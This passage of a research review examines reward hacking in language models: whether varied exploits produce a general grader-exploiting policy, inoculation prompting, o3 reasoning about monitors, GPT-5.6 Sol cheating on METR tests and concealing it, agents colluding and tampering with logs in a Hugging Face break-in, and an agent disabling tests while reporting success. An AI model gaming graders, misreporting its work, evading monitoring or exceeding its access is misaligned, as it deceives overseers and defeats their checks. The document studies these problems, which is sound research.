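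Golechha and colleagues repeated both versions with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. They used difficult programming problems with the same three exploits, all of which make the test program report success regardless of the answer. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack in most of the settings tried. When only the documents described the exploits, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did.

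Wider misalignment was less consistent. In the runs with documents alone, the models that learned to hack had average misalignment scores between 5.7% and 12.8% across the tests. One Olmo 7B run scored 65% on a test of whether a model would frame a colleague, but only 2.5% to 5.5% on three others. The documents may also have contributed directly, because misalignment rose in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning.

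Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment has the greater variety of exploits that Golechha and colleagues thought might lead to more misalignment. Its trained models scored close to zero on the six tests from the Anthropic study, except that Kimi sometimes failed the test of whether a model would disrupt monitoring, as it had before training. Other tests of character and behaviour also showed no clear change.

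| Study | Exploits rewarded in training | How the models learned of them | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Three | Documents or prompts | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | The same three | Documents, prompts or both | Some, inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | More than a handful | Discovery during training | Almost none |

Yudelson and Ivanov therefore consider the opposite prediction. A model that keeps using a few memorised exploits might develop a single identity as a reward hacker, while one that uses many different exploits might learn a set of strategies without such an identity. They admit that this explanation is partly after the fact, and that it is hard to rule out that they simply didn't train the models hard enough. They also think it unlikely that their environments are more diverse than Anthropic's. Anthropic's tasks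 may well have been more varied but had fewer exploits, so both hypotheses would need to be clear about whether the variety of tasks or of exploits matters.

These predictions can both be true, because one is about whether a model learns a procedure for finding flaws and the other is about whether it comes to see itself as a cheat. A model could learn to look for flaws in every grader it encounters without coming to think of itself as bad, so the absence of wider misalignment in Yudelson and Ivanov's models is little evidence about whether they have a general grader-exploiting policy. Their behavior in new environments is better evidence against such a policy.

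The studies also differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of variety. The documents may lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character, but misalignment also appeared in the versions that used only prompts. Kimi and GPT-OSS probably can become misaligned in this way, because both did when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on examples, though they may respond differently to reinforcement learning. Published results may also be unrepresentative. A commenter on the post reports that several private attempts to produce wider misalignment by rewarding hacks failed and were never published.

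Another difference is the KL penalty, a term that discourages a model from moving far from its starting behaviour. Golechha and colleagues found in a few runs that a higher penalty produced models that hacked while their written reasoning still described an honest attempt. These runs also showed less broad misalignment, but the models' reasoning could mislead anyone trying to tell from a transcript whether a model had looked for flaws. Yudelson and Ivanov didn't use this penalty, so it can't have distorted their transcripts.

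Yudelson and Ivanov's toolkit result is compatible with the simplicity argument, because their training may not have reached the critical diversity. They trained on one broad collection of environments and did not compare it with narrower ones, so they cannot tell whether more variety brought the models closer to a general search. Their result does count against the expectation that a moderate variety of exploits will be enough to produce one.

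### Permission to hack

The comparisons so far have varied the rewards or the environments. Inoculation prompting keeps both the same and changes the training prompts so that they permit or request the actions the grader rewards. Developers remove this permission when they test or deploy the model.

Golechha and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". Permission to exploit the grader could block this step, because a model that does so at the user's request is not doing anything bad. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models given permission still learned to hack, but that permission reduced the spread to wider misalignment.

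Khalifa and colleagues tested whether giving a model permission to hack during training also limits the hacking itself. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, which hacked in over 90% of puzzles after ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When they instructed the model to exploit the loophole during training but omitted the instruction at test time, hacking almost disappeared. However, the model's ability to solve the puzzles honestly suffered early in training and only partly recovered. Removing the few cheating examples before fine-tuning worked better. Hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

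Other results for inoculation are less encouraging. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B in six ways, with prompts that ranged from asking it to hack to telling it that hacking was misaligned. The model learned to hack in all six, and fastest when the prompt asked it to. On two tests, wider misalignment was highest after training with permission to hack, although inoculation should lower it. They consider the result unclear, and they ran this comparison with a KL penalty, which itself seems to reduce misalignment. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* also found that inoculation only partly worked when models discovered the exploit themselves.

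*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation with ways of penalising detected hacks. Qwen 3 4B was trained in two environments, a coding task with tests that the model can overwrite and a medical conversation that partly rewards sycophancy. Models trained with the best method performed about as well as models trained in an environment with no exploit. Penalties depend on detecting the hack, but inoculation does not, because an instruction that permits hacking can be added to every prompt.

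Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov instead added prompts that forbade hacking in extreme terms, hoping that a model that kept hacking would become more widely misaligned. Hacking and reward fell for a while and then rose again. The models never mentioned the prohibition in the transcripts, and the tests of wider misalignment showed almost no change. By contrast, Khalifa and colleagues suppressed hacking with a prohibition in place from the start of reinforcement learning, though honest performance also collapsed under the stricter version. A prohibition may have little effect once a model has a strong habit of hacking, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

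The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but permission clearly can change how far hacking spreads. This is a problem for any argument that counts only exploits, because two training runs with the same environments and the same rewarded exploits can produce models with different propensities if their prompts describe those exploits differently. With two such runs in *Physics of RL*, for example, the tendency to exploit might transfer only to prompts that give permission. A critical diversity measured in one run would then be wrong for the other.

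A model still faces pressure to compress what it learns when its training prompts permit hacking. To exploit 60 different graders, it could store 60 exploits or learn one way to find them. Even if inoculation succeeded completely, the model might have learned a general search for exploits that it uses only when a prompt allows it. The number of different exploits may therefore affect how a model stores its ability to hack, while the training prompts affect when it uses that ability.

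EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments show that a model's ability to find new types of exploit can differ from its tendency to look for them unprompted, since Qwen found them far more often when asked to look. To measure the two separately after reinforcement learning, researchers could adapt the test proposed for fine-tuning, which varies the number of kinds of exploit, and train each model both with and without permission to hack.

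## Observations of frontier models in tests and in use

The largest AI developers have presumably trained their models on far more environments than any experiment described so far, so if a critical diversity exists, these models are the most likely to have passed it. But developers keep their training environments secret, so outsiders can't count the exploits that training rewarded or tell whether an exploit seen in a test is new to the model. Observations can show how broadly these models exploit graders, but rarely that the variety of exploits in training was the cause.

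### Reasoning about graders in o3

OpenAI has let outside researchers examine versions of o3 from partway through its training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed o3 through a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. They tracked metagaming, their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. For example, when a prompt told o3 not to use code for its calculations, o3 reasoned about whether a monitor would see it using code.

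Metagaming became more common during this training, both on tests of whether a model behaves deceptively and on hard engineering tasks. In the 2025 anti-scheming study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya cite, the share of attempts at alignment tests in which o3 remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no environments of this kind. On one test, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. o3 also searched its working environment for the grader more often.

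Over the same period, the observed rate of successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very low, though the researchers may have missed some hacks. This fits poorly with the compression argument, which assumes that training rewards many exploits. The rise fits the mechanism in *Physics of RL* better, since thinking about the grader can raise reward even in an environment with no exploits, for instance by helping a model anticipate what a hidden test will check.

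Metagaming varied with the situation. In one test, o3 learned that a high score would block its deployment, and its reasoning about being evaluated increased over training. That reasoning did not increase in a second version, where a low score would block deployment. One of the researchers writes in a forum comment that metagaming is common on tasks that involve fixing bugs in a codebase and almost absent on very simple coding tasks.

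Reasoning about reward also didn't always change what o3 did. In a test where o3 could give a safety board false copies of its private survey answers, it considered a growing range of things that the test might reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. As Turner warned, a model that mentions reward may not seek reward for its own sake. A comment on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes o3 as often reasoning its way to the conclusion that the developers wanted the misaligned action, much as if it had written its own inoculation prompt. o3's vocabulary makes its motives even harder to infer. As training went on, it came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight, and it used "Redwood", the name of a research group, for almost anything to do with AI safety.

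A critic on LessWrong objects to the concept itself. Some test questions are so ambiguous that any careful reader would ask who wrote them and what answer the writer had in mind, and the critic sees nothing sinister in a model doing the same. That seems right for some of the published transcripts, but is less convincing when o3 weighs whether anyone could catch it breaking a rule.

Safety training reduced metagaming in some tests and not in others. In a test that tempts a model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7% between the end of this training and the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether o3's reasons had improved or the old ones had just stopped appearing in its written reasoning. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test where a high score blocks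 deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

### Instructions against hints

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a forum post, tests models with a prompt that asks for either an odd or an even number but hints that the grader rewards the opposite. The version of o3 from late in capabilities training followed the hint more often than an earlier version or the released model. It did so across different wordings, and even when the researchers wrote the hint in an almost unreadable programming language. It sometimes still followed the hint after they told it that doing so would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning. In some of these cases, it decided that the threat of review was a bluff.

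A collection of local exploits wouldn't explain o3's behavior, because o3 had to work out what the hint meant and then act on it. But the hint states what earns reward, so the test doesn't show whether o3 would look for a flaw that nobody had pointed out.

The motive is uncertain here too. In the discussion of the post, one commenter argues that only a model close to wanting reward on the current episode would cheat so openly, since a schemer would avoid giving itself away. One of the researchers replies that o3 had not yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to avoid cheating openly. The researcher concludes that "we can't tell" what kind of reward-seeker o3 was at this stage.

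Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, a later model, Anthropic used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, and found that the model represents more hackable and less hackable environments differently. This distinction grows during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. A shared representation of hackability might help a model with a toolkit of exploits by signalling when to try one, but it would serve no purpose in a set of unconnected habits.

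### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues published the most direct test so far of how models respond to new information about a grader. The obvious method would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. But a model may not believe the statement, or may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want. When they tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style. They therefore changed the model's beliefs through fine-tuning:

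1. They chose a harmless stylistic choice that comes up often in programming. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with a longer loop.
2. They invented two worlds. In one, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
3. For each preference, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. The documents describe what each party wants and never how AI models behave, so a model can't simply imitate them.
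4. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each world.
5. They gave both copies coding tasks that don't mention these preferences, and compared how often each copy used comprehensions.

Write $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ for the rate of comprehensions in the copy that believes the grader $G$ wants them and the other party $D$ doesn't. The result is the gap

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows users, and zero for one that ignores both. To combine results from different tasks, Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% is a larger change than a rise from 50% to 60%.

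The conflict between the two parties is essential because, in an earlier version, the documents described only one party's preference and models generalised it to the others. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents saying that European law required comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must agree, and used them. A model that learns only the grader's preference might similarly infer that users share it, and comply for the users' sake.

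To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of GPT-OSS 120B to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for each version, with a gap of 81 percentage points between the grader and users for the version trained to please the grader. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, partly because the original GPT-OSS already favoured the grader.

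### What the new beliefs changed

They then tested o3 at four points in its capabilities training, using three stylistic choices and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew over training, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gap changed little when two parties other than the grader disagreed, so later versions of o3 had not just become more responsive to documents in general. The growth was clear on the short Python tasks but mixed on a set of longer programming exercises.

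Another experiment tested whether o3 would keep a promise, which matters more than style. To finish a coding task, the model needed a tool that it could access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of o3 learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Early in training, o3 broke the promise 40% of the time under the first belief and 24% under the second. Late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%.

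Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tasks. The table compares all of these gaps.

| Model and behaviour | Gap before or early in training | Gap after or late in training |
|---|---|---|
| o3, breaking the promise | 16 points | 78 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B, using comprehensions | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, using comprehensions | 2 points | 15 points |

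A model that had learned only local exploits or a toolkit should respond little to this kind of information, because a preference for comprehensions is hardly an exploit. The large gaps are therefore evidence against either as a full description of late o3 or the GPT-OSS hacker. The promise experiment also distinguishes a reward-seeker from a pure general grader-exploiting policy, which would keep exploiting a flaw even when honesty earned more reward. Late o3 mostly kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, as a reward-seeker would. However, both beliefs lowered early o3's rate of promise-breaking well below its level before fine-tuning, so the documents also seem to have made honesty more salient in general.

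The result for the two hackers can be reconciled with the toolkit that Yudelson and Ivanov found in models trained from the same starting points. The documents described what the grader rewarded, so the models didn't have to find out. In the maze task, the trained models rarely looked for the flaw but exploited it when they did look. Both results are consistent with models that pursue the score more than they did before training but still put little effort into investigating how it works.

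The study does not show whether variety matters, because no comparison varied the number of kinds of exploit. Late o3 had more training than early o3, and the hackers, unlike the original models, had been rewarded for hacking. The evidence of growth over training comes from a single run of a single model. Small gaps are hard to interpret, because a model may learn the new facts and fail to recall them during a task. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably, and they warn that more capable models might notice that someone had altered their beliefs. A commenter on their study asked whether the method works partly because no developer yet uses such a measurement in training.

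### Cheating on METR's tests

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software for running agents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the testing software, extracted hidden answers, and made some effort to conceal what it had done.

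METR measures a model's ability by how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if its cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Because of the cheating, METR considers neither figure a reliable measure of the model's ability.

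These results show a strong propensity to cheat on software tasks with automatic scoring. They are weaker evidence of how the model finds its exploits. Developers train heavily on tasks of this kind, so GPT-5.6 Sol could have learned many separate exploits that work well on METR's tasks. Its attempts to hide the cheating suggest that it considered how someone would judge its work, although it could also have learned concealment as another trick.

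Written reasoning may be becoming less useful for settling such questions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol might be worse at recognising tests, or it might recognise them without writing that it does.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. Cotra also wrote the 2022 essay on the training game.

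Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately but communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's summary of the report, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the main motive was to understand how the scorer had been built.

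This behavior goes well beyond a toolkit. Yudelson and Ivanov's models usually tried a familiar exploit and stopped, whereas these agents kept investigating the grader after they already had a cheat. It is the clearest known case of models doing what a general grader-exploiting policy would do. However, such a policy would be unusually easy to mistake for ordinary competence here, because cybersecurity tests measure the ability to find flaws in software, and the agents were using that ability on the scorer, which is also software. We can't conclude from the incident that the same models would investigate a human rater or an AI judge as persistently.

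The 1,200 agents don't amount to 1,200 independent observations, because they shared messages and a few could have done the investigating while the rest followed. Also, according to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed.

### Whether models pursue reward in everyday use

Many people who use the same models for ordinary work seldom see anything like this. The critic of metagaming argues in the same August 2026 essay that a good theory has to explain both observations. If GPT-5.6 Sol approached every task the way it did in METR's findings, the critic writes, it would be nearly useless, because it would waste effort looking for graders and answer keys that don't exist. The critic uses the model almost every day to discuss software design and write code, and has hardly ever seen it cheat.

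The essay distinguishes two possible results of training on rewards. A reflex stays the same whatever the model learns during a conversation, while flexible pursuit of reward changes as the model learns more about what will succeed. The critic's example of a reflex is the mannered prose of Claude Fable 5, which may come from AI judges that were easy to please. If a user objects to a mannerism, Fable can explain why it doesn't work on that user, and then repeats it. A model trying to please the user, or a judge standing in for the user, should have stopped.

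Reflexes in this sense are close to local exploits, except that some have very broad triggers. The critic claims that nearly all the bad habits in everyday use are reflexes, and suggests that flexible pursuit appears mainly when a task looks like it will be graded. Training tasks and benchmarks are easy to tell apart from real users' messages, so a model could learn a separate policy for each. The critic presents this as a hypothesis to test, and the supporting evidence is informal. When the critic gave Claude models a numerical score to improve, they fixated on the number and exploited its weaknesses, but they produced much better work when they got the scoring criteria as guidance, without a score.

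Greenblatt reports worse experiences in the essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describing models that oversell their work and sometimes cheat. He often leaves agents to work alone for a long time on very difficult tasks, and expects fewer of these problems when a person works closely with the model. He also finds that agents become more likely to cheat as they put more work into a task. The critic replies that the problems Greenblatt lists look like reflexes, because they persist even when the model understands that the user dislikes them.

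One of the metagaming researchers disagrees, and cites the study by Højmark and colleagues as evidence that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The critic accepts that result, but the two still disagree about how often models do this outside tests and training. OpenAI's figures suggest that explicit reasoning about graders is rare in actual use. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample. These figures exclude any such reasoning that the models didn't write down.

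The critic's experience is good evidence against the extreme case, in which a model pursues reward in every context. It is much weaker evidence against a general grader-exploiting policy, because a model with that policy would hack only where it inferred a grader. A discussion of software design has no score or answer key, so even such a model might find nothing to exploit and simply help.

Reward-seeking could also produce good behaviour in use. One commenter on the essay guesses that developers also train coding agents on realistic prompts with complicated scoring criteria. If a model can't guess how to exploit such a grader, the easiest way to score well is to do what the user wants. A reward-seeker trained this way would help users in ordinary work and cheat on weak tests, because in each case that is the easiest way to score well.

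Another commenter points out a problem for the view that a single policy covers all graders. Models attack the software that scores their code, but the commenter knows of no reports of similar attacks on the AI judges that score their conversation. The reason may be that flattery and polished prose already earn nearly full marks, or that such attacks are too hard. If neither is true, models may have learned to search for flaws in code graders but to rely on fixed habits with judges.

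The comparison between tests and everyday use also doesn't isolate the effect of a grader, because graded tasks tend to be long and unsupervised, whereas people usually check in often on ordinary work. One user describes telling a coding agent to keep going until a few hundred tests passed. Hours later the agent reported success, but it had disabled 15 tests as impossible and hard-coded answers for ten others. The visible target, the long unsupervised run, or the difficulty of the task could have led to this.

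An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a model the same coding tasks, with the same flaw in the tests, in four versions. The tasks would either display a score or read like a request from a colleague, and each type would be run with and without regular messages from a person. If models hack because they infer a grader, displaying a score should increase hacking whether or not a person is present. If they hack because they lack supervision, the messages should have a larger effect than the score. Researchers could then replace the flaw with one that no familiar exploit fits. A model that relies on reflexes would repeat its old exploits or do the task, while a model that flexibly pursues reward would investigate the grader.
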